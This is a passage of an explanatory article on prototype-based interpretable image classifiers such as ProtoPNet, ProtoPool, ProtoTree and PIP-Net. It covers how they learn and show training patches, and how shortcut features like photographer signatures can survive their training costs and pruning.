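# Prototypical image patches: finding the features a vision model uses to tell classes apart

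## What prototypical patches are meant to show

A prototypical patch is a small piece of a training image that represents a feature an image classifier associates with a class, such as the striped wing of a bird species or the muzzle of a horse. Researchers show people these patches to explain what the classifier has learned. The classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list.

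A classifier can label photographs of horses correctly nearly every time without its user knowing what in the photographs leads to the label. It may be using the animal, the rider, the fence around the paddock, or something unrelated to horses. Accuracy will look fine in all of these cases as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. For example, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a horse classifier that relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of the picture.

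Users can check prototypical patches by eye, and would be reassured to see muzzles and legs rather than lettering. How reassured they should be depends on how a method picks its patches, which depends on how a network represents an image.

### From pixels to a grid of embeddings

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing patches, because two photographs of the same muzzle in different light may share hardly any pixel values. Networks instead compute an embedding (also called a latent vector), a list of numbers that describes an image or one patch of it. The backbone is the part of the network that computes embeddings, and the feature grid is the array of patch embeddings it produces for one image.

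A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer. The grid of cells usually gets coarser with depth, while the list of numbers in each cell gets longer. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) fed their bird classifier colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and got a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each. That makes 49 embeddings per image. Each nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the cell's receptive field (the set of input pixels that can influence it) is usually much larger.

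*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts by cutting an image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into squares with sides of $P$ pixels, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With 224 by 224 pixels and $P = 16$, that is 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network turns these into a vector of fixed length, adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and passes the whole sequence through layers of self-attention, which update each patch's vector with a weighted mix of the others. The network outputs one vector per patch, which may carry information from anywhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that parts of the network draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers. The output vector for the patch over the horse's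 ear therefore probably represents mostly the ear, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

Many recent methods take their grid of patch features from a pretrained backbone without changing its weights. A common choice is DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained on unlabeled images. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) uses a large version, with 1,024 numbers per patch, to tell male from female gazelles in camera-trap pictures. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a microscope-control system, uses a smaller version with 384 numbers per patch.

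Two embeddings are alike if they are close together or if they point the same way. Euclidean distance measures closeness: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the root. Cosine similarity measures direction:

$$\cos(z, p) = \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite), and it ignores length. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see the difference. Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and compare four patches with it:

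| Patch embedding | Distance to (3, 4) | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| (−4, 3) | 7.1 | 0.00 |
| (−3, −4) | 10.0 | −1.00 |

The best match is (4, 3) by distance but (6, 8) by cosine, because (6, 8) points in the same direction as the vector being matched but is twice as long. The choice of measure can change which patch a user sees. The two measures agree on the best match if every vector is first scaled to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine. Chen and colleagues use squared distance, while Boneh Shitrit and colleagues use cosine.

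Neither number is meaningful unless the backbone puts patches of similar things near each other, and how well it does so varies with training. To check this, one can pick a patch and colour all the others by their cosine similarity to it. *ReCoCo* (2026) includes such maps for an older training method, iBOT, and a new one. With iBOT, high similarity stays close to the chosen patch, while with the new method it covers the whole object and reaches other objects of the same class in the picture. Siméoni and colleagues report that in large models these maps get worse as training goes on, and they had to devise a remedy. A different backbone may well pick a different patch as the most similar one in the training set.

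### What a patch adds to a heatmap

The more familiar answer to the horse question is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of a picture by how much they mattered for the class score. A good one would show whether the horse or the fence mattered, but it is much less help in finding which features of the horse counted. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker whose heatmap highlights the area around the black eye and the red stripe on the head. The map doesn't show whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Their heatmaps for other bird species also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body.

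Cynthia Rudin, one of Chen's co-authors, gives a starker example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A dog photograph's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested heatmaps on people. The heatmaps helped participants notice some features the network was sensitive to but hardly helped them predict its output for new images.

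A prototypical patch adds a known case by showing the user that a region of the new picture resembles a region of a training picture, much as a birdwatcher might say that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow. This narrows down what the model is responding to but does not settle it. In their survey of the field, *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that a match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it. Several patches for the same feature help because the user can look for what they have in common, but the user still has to guess.

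There are two ways to get such patches. One is to build them into the model, as a prototypical part network does. The network learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors in the same space as the patch embeddings, and computes its class scores from how similar an image's patches are to them. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the image. Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet was the first such network.

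A post-hoc method searches a trained model's embeddings for patches that recur in a class. Chen and colleagues object that these patches play no part in the model's computation, so explanations built on them are "not always faithful to the classification decisions". That seems right, but most classifiers in use have no prototypes, as Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge, and for those the only alternative to a post-hoc search is to build a new model.

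Some methods fall in between. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) describes a trial that took prototypes from the 49 patch embeddings of an already trained network. The trial kept the network's backbone but replaced its decision rule with a vote among the patches on the class, and accuracy dropped.

### Typical, distinguishing, or relied on

If a method returns a patch of brown flank for the class "horse", a user could take it to mean that such flanks are typical of horse photographs, that they distinguish horse photographs from the rest, or that the classifier relies on them. These three claims are easy to confuse, but none of them follows from the others.

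Researchers were separating typical from distinguishing patches before deep networks became dominant in computer vision. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) looked for patches that were both "representative", meaning that they appear often, and "discriminative", meaning that they differ enough from the rest of the visual world. A plain wall is a good category and appears often, but it makes a poor detector. They trained a small detector for each group of similar patches, ran it on the image collection under study and on a large set of random photographs, and scored it by the share of its detections that fell in the collection. In a made-up example, a grass detector that fires 200 times in a set of horse photographs and 1,800 times in the random set scores 0.1, while a muzzle detector that fires 90 times and 10 times scores 0.9, even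 though grass is much more typical of the horse photographs. Their method did rank patches of horse muzzles and horse legs highly.

Whether a feature is distinguishing also depends on which classes are being compared. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) collected image crops for the six most important concepts (internal features) that a network used in favour of "Alaskan malamute", and did the same for "Siberian husky". The two sets looked very similar. Dog heads distinguish huskies from flutes, but they explain almost nothing about why the network chose husky over malamute.

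Reliance is harder to establish because it requires changing something and seeing whether the output changes, not just looking at patches. The same study tested the effect of a person in the picture, which few users would have listed as a difference between two breeds of dog. It pasted a person into the lower right of sixty images that the network had mostly classified as huskies. The average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score. Pasting in black pixels instead lowered it only to 0.342, so most of the drop came from adding the person rather than from covering parts of the dog.

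Without such a test, even a strong match can mislead. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate an internal feature are not always the ones where the feature matters for the prediction. The in-between method with the voting patches raises a similar problem. Some of its bird prototypes showed background, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model had learned to exploit background cues. It may have, but bird photographs contain a lot of branch and sky, and any method that summarises all their patches will return some of it, whether or not the original classifier used it.

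The features most typical of a class are often the ones a model relies on to recognise it. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023) switched off the most frequent prototype for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy dropped sharply for most of them. But these were the classes most strongly tied to a single prototype, so the effect would probably be smaller for the average class.

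### Artefacts, shortcuts and faithfulness

An artefact is a feature that goes with a class in the dataset but does not belong to it. More formally, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls a correlation between a class and a feature spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds are mostly on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Which features are relevant depends on the task, so a model meant to recognise habitats should use the water and ignore the bird.

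A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artefact to predict the class. Not every model trained on a dataset with an artefact learns the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues' other horse classifier, for instance, was unaffected by the source tag. Models learn shortcuts because training gives them only images and labels, with no indication of which features should connect the two, and the artefact is often easier to learn. Many papers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

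In Boneh Shitrit and colleagues' gazelle photographs, habitat, camera site, season and time of day all vary with where and when each sex is photographed, so a model could tell males from females by the scenery. They tested the model on different cameras from those used in training, which guards against it memorising particular sites but would not catch a shortcut that holds across sites, such as season. Looking at the patches might. The hope, as Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) describe it in *This looks more like that*, is that if a prototypical part network has learned an artefact, one of its prototypes should show it and could then be deleted, but their own experiments went against this.

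Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Horse muzzles are a very plausible explanation for the label "horse", and would be just as plausible if the classifier used only the source tag. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be inaccurate somewhere.

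Researchers disagree about whether prototypical part networks are automatically faithful. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, hold that the networks' reasoning is correct by design, because the similarities shown to users are the ones that produce the class score. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone checks it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nauta and Seifert make an exception for the step that turns a prototype, which is a vector, into a picture of a patch. Users depend on that picture to work out what the prototype stands for.

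### The bird photographs

Most of the experiments on prototypical patches use CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Many of the species differ only in details such as a wing bar or the colour of the head, so it makes sense to explain a classification in terms of parts. The photographs come with a bounding box around the bird and keypoints that mark its body parts. The networks can learn without the keypoints, so researchers can use them afterwards to check whether all the patches for one prototype show the same part of the bird.

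For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bounding boxes, which removes much of the background that a network could otherwise use as a shortcut. Their results therefore probably understate how often prototypes would land on branches or water in uncropped photographs. Elhadri and colleagues, who reviewed 53 papers, note that there is little work outside fine-grained recognition, the task of telling closely related classes apart. Success with sparrows is fairly weak evidence about classes like horses and cars, which differ in almost everything, including where people photograph them.

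## How a prototypical part network learns its patches and classifies with them

ProtoPNet, whose final version appeared in 2019, grew out of a network whose prototypes were whole images. Li, Liu and colleagues presented that earlier network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017). It used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. For handwritten digits, the encoder turned 784 pixels into 40 numbers. The network also learned 15 prototypes of 40 numbers each. It classified a digit by computing the squared distance from the digit's vector to every prototype and taking a weighted sum of those distances for each class. The decoder could also turn the prototypes into images, and most of them looked like real handwriting.

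The drawn prototypes looked real because of two extra terms in the training objective. One kept every prototype close to at least one training image, and the other kept every training image close to at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues removed the first term in a test on pictures of cars, the drawn prototypes stopped looking like real images. When they removed the second, some prototypes were nearly alike and the set no longer covered the data. The prototype network was almost as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network, scoring 99.22% against 99.23% on the digits and 93.5% against 94.2% on judging the angle from which a car is seen.

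ProtoPNet keeps the distances, the weighted sums and the requirement that every training image has a prototype nearby, but its prototypes represent parts of images, and each belongs to a single class. It has no decoder. Chen and colleagues found that decoders trained on natural photographs, such as those in CUB, fail to produce realistic prototypes, so they show each prototype as a patch of a training photograph instead.

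Patches cut from real photographs always look realistic, but they don't show which features the network ignores. Li and colleagues' drawn cars all had the same average colour, and they took this as a sign that the network ignored colour when judging the angle. A real patch shows colour, texture and every other detail, whether or not the embedding retains any of it.

### From a photograph to class scores

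The backbone turns a bird photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of embeddings. It consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, plus two small layers that process each grid cell separately. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length as one cell's embedding. Comparing every prototype with every cell requires computing 98,000 squared distances per photograph.

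The network then converts each distance into a similarity score. For a patch embedding $z$ and a prototype $p$, with $d^2 = \|z - p\|^2$, the score is

$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when patch and prototype coincide. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the scores look like this:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
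|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

The logarithm makes the score rise steeply for near-exact matches. Reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 points, almost as much as going from no resemblance to a squared distance of 0.1. Even a poor match scores slightly above zero.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which is the prototype's activation:

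$$g_p(x) = \max_{z \,\in\, \text{patches}(f(x))} s(z, p)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature grid of photograph $x$. Taking the maximum discards where the prototype matches and how many times, so two wing bars count the same as one, and the score does not depend on whether the head is above or below the wing.

The last layer computes a score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum of all the activations, $\sum_j w_{kj}\, g_{p_j}(x)$. The softmax function then turns the 200 class scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

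Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. A prototype for the head of that species has an activation of 3.954, and one for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow has an activation of 1.447. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31, so the best match for the clay-coloured head is some sixteen times closer by that measure. What the two activations contribute to the class scores depends on the weights. For most of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. By the end, the weights for other classes are close to 0. If the weight for a prototype's own class stays at 1, the two heads contribute the following:

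| Weights | Clay-coloured sparrow | Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 3.954 − 0.724 = 3.230 | 1.447 − 1.977 = −0.530 |
| 1 and 0 | 3.954 | 1.447 |

The clay-coloured sparrow's total score over all prototypes is 27.895. The four other species in the illustration, none of them a sparrow, score between 4.7 and 5.7. Their scores average about half a point per prototype, which corresponds to a squared distance of roughly 1.5.

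A second example, which uses the final weights, is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The three best-matching prototypes of that species have activations of 6.499, 4.392 and 3.890. Multiplied by their weights of 1.180, 1.127 and 1.108, they contribute 7.669, 4.950 and 4.310 points. The species' total is 32.736, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The difference of nearly 16 points makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable as the red-cockaded. The three best matches supply just over half of the red-bellied woodpecker's total, and weaker matches supply the rest.

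The same breakdown of points can help trace mistakes. An early version of the paper includes a Wilson's warbler that the network misclassified as a prothonotary warbler, with 18.698 points for prothonotary and 15.979 for Wilson's. The breakdown shows that the bird's wing matched a prothonotary prototype, and that its head was closer to a prothonotary head than to either of the Wilson's heads shown. A user can see which comparison went wrong, but not why the network scored those two heads as similar.

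### Learning the prototypes

Training has three stages, and the prototypes take shape in the first. The training set has only about 30 photographs per species, so Chen and colleagues rotated, skewed, distorted and flipped them to make about 1,200. With only these photographs and their species labels, the network adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that each reduce a cost, while the last layer's weights stay at 1 and −0.5. The cost has three parts:

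$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The cluster cost, Clst, and the separation cost, Sep, are specific to prototypes:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \,\in\, \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \|z - p_j\|^2$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \,\in\, \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \|z - p_j\|^2$$

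There are $n$ training photographs, $y_i$ is the species in photograph $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of that species' prototypes. The cluster cost for one photograph is the squared distance between the closest pair among its 49 patches and its species' ten prototypes. Minimising the cost pulls that pair together. One good match per photograph is enough, so the other 48 patches can be far from all ten prototypes.

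The separation cost comes from the same search, run over the 1,990 prototypes of the other species. Its minus sign makes training push the closest patch and prototype apart. A single patch near another species' prototype is therefore enough to raise the cost. In the early version of the paper, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.1 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so the pull has ten times the weight of the push.

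Both loss terms change the patch embeddings as well as the prototypes, because the backbone is also being trained. Distance in the trained network's embedding space therefore doesn't depend only on how alike two patches look. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) found pairs of prototypes that show nearly the same feature, such as a bright belly with greyish wings, but lie far apart in the embedding space. They attribute this to the training, which pushes prototypes of different species apart even when the species share the feature, and they argue that it can make predictions unstable.

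### Why the costs reward an artefact as readily as a wing bar

Suppose that three candidate prototypes are competing to represent one species of sparrow. The first shows green foliage, which also appears behind many other birds. The second shows a wing bar that only this species has. The third shows a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on this species' pictures. The distances in this table are invented, and the activations follow from the formula:

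| Prototype | Squared distance, own species | Squared distance, other species | Activation, own species | Activation, other species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Wing bar | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.93 | 0.75 |
| Signature | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.93 | 0.75 |

All three do equally well on the cluster cost. The foliage prototype does badly on the separation cost, because patches from photographs of other species are very close to it. It also raises the cross-entropy, because on a photograph of a warbler among leaves it adds 3.93 points to the sparrow's score and, through the weight of −0.5, takes 1.96 points off the warbler's. Gradient descent will tend to move it towards something that the warbler's photographs lack. The costs therefore favour patches that distinguish a class over patches that are merely typical of it.

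The rows for the wing bar and the signature are identical because the costs depend only on distances and species labels, which don't indicate which patches show the bird. A signature may even work better as a prototype, because it looks the same wherever it appears, while a wing bar changes with pose and light. The signature also doesn't have to appear in every photograph of the species. The cluster cost counts only the nearest of the ten prototypes, so one prototype can match the signed photographs while the others match the rest.

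Prototypes can also show background that classes share, since the loss terms only discourage it. In the early version of their paper, Chen and colleagues show prototypes of plain green background, and a photograph of a downy woodpecker that matches green patches from photographs of a warbler and a hummingbird. They note that the green helps somewhat, because a bird among leaves is unlikely to be a seabird, but that it can also cause errors, because many species live in woods. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the early networks' background prototypes to biases in the datasets.

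### Projection onto training patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that need not match any real patch, so there is nothing to show a user. Projection is the second stage, and it replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch from its own class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|^2$$

$Z_j$ contains every patch of every training photograph of the prototype's species, which is about 1,470 patches for 30 photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *ProtoPNet*, the code package for the paper, use the original photographs here and not the distorted copies, so users see pictures that someone actually took. From this point on, the prototype is exactly the embedding of a known patch. (Drawing that patch on the photograph is a separate step with problems of its own.)

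Two prototypes of a species can end up as the same patch, because no term in the training loss requires them to differ. In the early version, this happened to two prototypes of the common tern, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues treat them as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646, which doesn't change the class scores but leaves the species with fewer than ten distinct patches.

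Replacing the prototype vectors during projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a photograph classified correctly before projection keeps its label if projection moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct class scored far enough above the others.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The patch of the photograph that is nearest to a prototype is the same one before and after projection.
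- Each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. For prototypes of the wrong classes, the fraction can be at most about a fifth. Every prototype of the correct class must also have had a patch of the photograph within a distance of 1 to begin with.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes.
- A prototype's weight is 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

Under these assumptions, the correct class can lose at most $\Delta$ points and any other class can gain at most $\Delta$, where

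$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A lead of $2\Delta$ is therefore safe. With ten prototypes per class, this lead is 13.9 to 16.2 points, depending on $\delta$.

This margin is hard to meet. Even the woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points, in an example the network got clearly right, falls inside that range, though the comparison is rough because that lead comes from the finished network. The theorem describes the worst case, in which every prototype shifts in the most harmful direction, and real changes are probably much smaller.

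The assumptions don't fit the training procedure perfectly. When the network first projects its prototypes, the weights for other classes are still −0.5 rather than 0. The cluster cost is meant to keep the movements small, but it only acts on a prototype that is the closest one for some photograph. Li and colleagues used a separate term to keep every prototype near some training image. ProtoPNet has no equivalent, so a prototype that is never the closest could be far from any patch at projection. Cross-entropy does pull such a prototype toward patches of its own species to some extent, because responding to them raises the correct score.

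Where the theorem applies, it covers only the predicted label. If a prototype lay between a group of wing patches and a group of branch patches, projection will replace it with a patch from one group, and users will see a wing or a branch with no sign that the prototype was a mixture. Elhadri and colleagues note that later papers contain less theory than this one, and that their theory concerns the prototypes after projection.

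### Fitting the last layer

In the third stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay as they are and only the weights of the last layer change. The network minimises

$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}|$$

The second term penalises the absolute value of every weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, there are 398,000 such weights and only 2,000 that connect a prototype to its own class. The penalty drives most of the 398,000 close to zero. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

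Chen and colleagues want these weights near zero so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it has nothing resembling a warbler". Explanations made of positive matches are also easier to read. The fit improves accuracy after projection without changing the patches.

The fit could reduce the influence of a bad prototype, because the weight between a prototype and its own class can fall. It probably would do so for a foliage prototype, which responds to every species and so doesn't help separate them. But a signature that appears only on one species' photographs helps classify the training data, so the fit is likely to keep or raise the weight of a prototype that detects it.

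### Pruning

Chen and colleagues added an optional step to remove background prototypes that remain after training. For each projected prototype, it finds the $k$ nearest patches in the whole training set and counts how many come from the prototype's own class. If the count is below a threshold $r$, it deletes the prototype. *ProtoPNet_ICW1*, an adaptation of the published code, defaults to $k = 6$ and $r = 3$, and refits the last layer for 100 iterations after the deletions.

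The idea behind pruning is that foliage looks alike behind every bird. If the six patches nearest to a foliage prototype come from five species, at most two of them can be from the prototype's own species, so pruning removes the prototype. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) presents pruning as a remedy for prototypes that focus on the background.

But the rule only measures how mixed the neighbours' labels are, which doesn't reliably indicate whether a patch shows background. It can delete a patch that shows part of the bird, such as a pale belly shared by three related sparrow species, because the patch may have two neighbours from each species.

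The signature from the earlier example survives pruning because all six of its nearest patches come from the species whose photographs carry it. A stricter threshold would remove more of the prototypes that show bellies shared between species, but a prototype with six out of six passes at any setting. Real background confined to one class also survives, such as open sea if only one species in the dataset was photographed offshore. Pruning therefore removes the background that is least useful for separating the classes and keeps the background that a network could use as a shortcut. A user who assumes the pruned set is free of background would be more misled than one who never pruned.

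*ProtoMIL* (2021), which adapts the method to microscope slides of tissue, sets the threshold automatically. It limits the share of prototypes to be removed and looks for the smallest drop in training accuracy. This is sensible if the aim is a smaller model, but it makes it even less likely that artefacts are removed, since removing a useful one would lower training accuracy.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that the rule could remove at most 30% of the prototypes. So most prototypes have neighbours mainly from their own class, which is the purpose of the separation cost.

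### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks that had the same backbones but no prototypes, using CUB photographs cropped to the bird. The figures are percentages of test photographs classified correctly:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
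| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The prototypes improved the accuracy of the two VGG networks, the oldest designs in the table, and lowered that of the others by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. Adding up the class scores of several ProtoPNets brought the accuracy to 84.8%, but the explanation then had several times as many prototypes.

The early version of the paper also includes results for uncropped photographs, on which a ProtoPNet based on VGG-16 reached 71.4% and the plain network 70.4%. In classifying tumours on mammograms as malignant or benign, ProtoPNet scored 82.6% and the plain network 84.0%. Later prototype networks have beaten all of the bird results, but in 2019 those results were good evidence that a classifier could base its scores on visible patches and lose little accuracy on this kind of task.

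## How later networks share, limit and combine prototypes

Checking everything a ProtoPNet has learned about CUB means looking through 2,000 patches, many of which repeat each other. Dozens of species have pale bellies, for example, but each species needs its own prototype for them. Elhadri and colleagues blame this repetition on the early networks' fixed number of prototypes per class. Most later designs let classes share prototypes or limit how many a class can use, and some also change how the network compares a patch with a prototype. These choices affect which patches a user sees for a class, and sometimes what a patch means.

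### Sharing between classes

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues turned to merging after finding that about 30% of the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning deletes showed significant parts, not background. Each step takes the most similar pairs, perhaps 5% of the total, and deletes one prototype from each pair. The class that had the deleted prototype then uses the remaining one. The last layer is then briefly refit.

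Prototypes that look alike can lie far apart in the embedding space, so ProtoPShare compares their activations instead. For prototypes $p$ and $q$ and training photographs $x$, the similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_x \big(g_p(x) - g_q(x)\big)^2}$$

One measure counts two prototypes as similar if each training photograph activates them about equally. In a test, 57 people compared pairs chosen this way with the pairs closest in embedding space. They found the pairs chosen by the measure more consistent in 195 of 285 answers and less consistent in 61. But the measure ignores where in the photograph each match occurs, so it could in principle pair a prototype of a belly with one of the branch that always appears beneath it.

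One merged prototype replaced eighteen from seventeen species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings. The surviving patch still comes from its original species, so a user who asks about one sparrow may see the belly of another. The patch shows a feature the two share. Merging prototypes at random also preserved accuracy surprisingly well, even with half of them gone, so accuracy is a weak check on whether merged patches belong together.

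In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) describe ProtoPool, a network that learns during training which prototypes classes should share. It has a common pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 species in CUB, and each species has ten slots to fill from the pool. Each slot starts with an equal probability for every prototype. Training adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually concentrates them until nearly all of a slot's probability is on one prototype. An extra loss term discourages two slots of the same species from having the same prototype. If every slot is filled, each prototype serves about ten species on average, and projection searches the photographs of all those species for the patch nearest to the prototype.

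In ProtoPool's illustration, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three that the other lacks, for the head and wing feathers. The yellow patches help to tell both birds from a sparrow, but not from each other. In ProtoPNet every patch is supposed to distinguish its class, whereas with a shared pool the combination of patches has to do so. A user therefore also needs to see the patches of similar species to know which ones tell the classes apart.

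ProtoPool also replaces the maximum similarity with a "focal" similarity, the maximum minus the mean over all cells:

$$g_p(x) = \max_{z} s(z,p) - \operatorname*{mean}_{z} s(z,p)$$

Suppose a foliage prototype scores 4 on 30 of the 49 cells and 0.5 on the rest. Its mean is 2.64, so its focal score is 4 − 2.64 = 1.36. A wing-bar prototype that scores 4 on one cell and 0.5 on the rest has a focal score of 3.43. Compact features therefore score higher than ones that fill the picture. But a photographer's signature is also compact, and would score as high as the wing bar.

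Focal similarity is meant to produce clearer patches, and it hardly affected accuracy, which was 85.5% with it and 85.3% without. Forty raters gave the highlighted features an average salience of 3.66 out of 5 with it and 2.85 without. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, which retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under common conditions, found that ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most. It attributes this to background that recurs across classes and so makes a good shared prototype. Both results can be true, because a background object such as a twig can be as compact as a bird's wing bar.

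### Asking what is absent

ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node the network checks whether a prototype is present in the photograph, and the result determines the next node. A balanced tree with about 200 nodes reaches a species in only seven or eight checks, so the explanation for one photograph is short.

Some of those checks will find no match. The ProtoPool paper gives the example of a tree that classifies a bird as a sparrow because the photograph contains no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings. Many other birds also lack these features. Some of the patches a user sees for a class therefore show features that the class doesn't have. Relying on absent features can also hide a shortcut. If one species' photographs have a signature on them, the signature's absence can help to identify a different species,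 and nothing in that species' own photographs would look suspicious.

ProtoTree reached 82.2% on CUB with 202 prototypes, and ProtoPool reached 85.5% with the same number and the same type of backbone.

### PIP-Net

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each of the $D$ dimensions of a patch embedding as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors. It can therefore have at most $D$ prototypes, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) points out. The limit is 768 with the backbone used in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which compares PIP-Net with other chest X-ray classifiers.

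The network first applies a softmax to each patch's list. For patch $l$ and prototype $j$,

$$\hat z_{l,j} = \frac{e^{z_{l,j}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{D} e^{z_{l,k}}}$$

The prototypes now compete for the patch, because their shares of it add up to 1. A prototype's activation $a_j$ is its largest share of any patch in the image, and the score of class $c$ is

$$o_c = \sum_{j} w_{c,j}\, a_j, \qquad w_{c,j} \ge 0$$

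No prototype can count against a class. The softmax divides each patch among 768 prototypes, and training has to make the shares lopsided because the softmax alone would also allow an even split. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, overstates the softmax's effect when it describes it as forcing each patch to belong to exactly one prototype.

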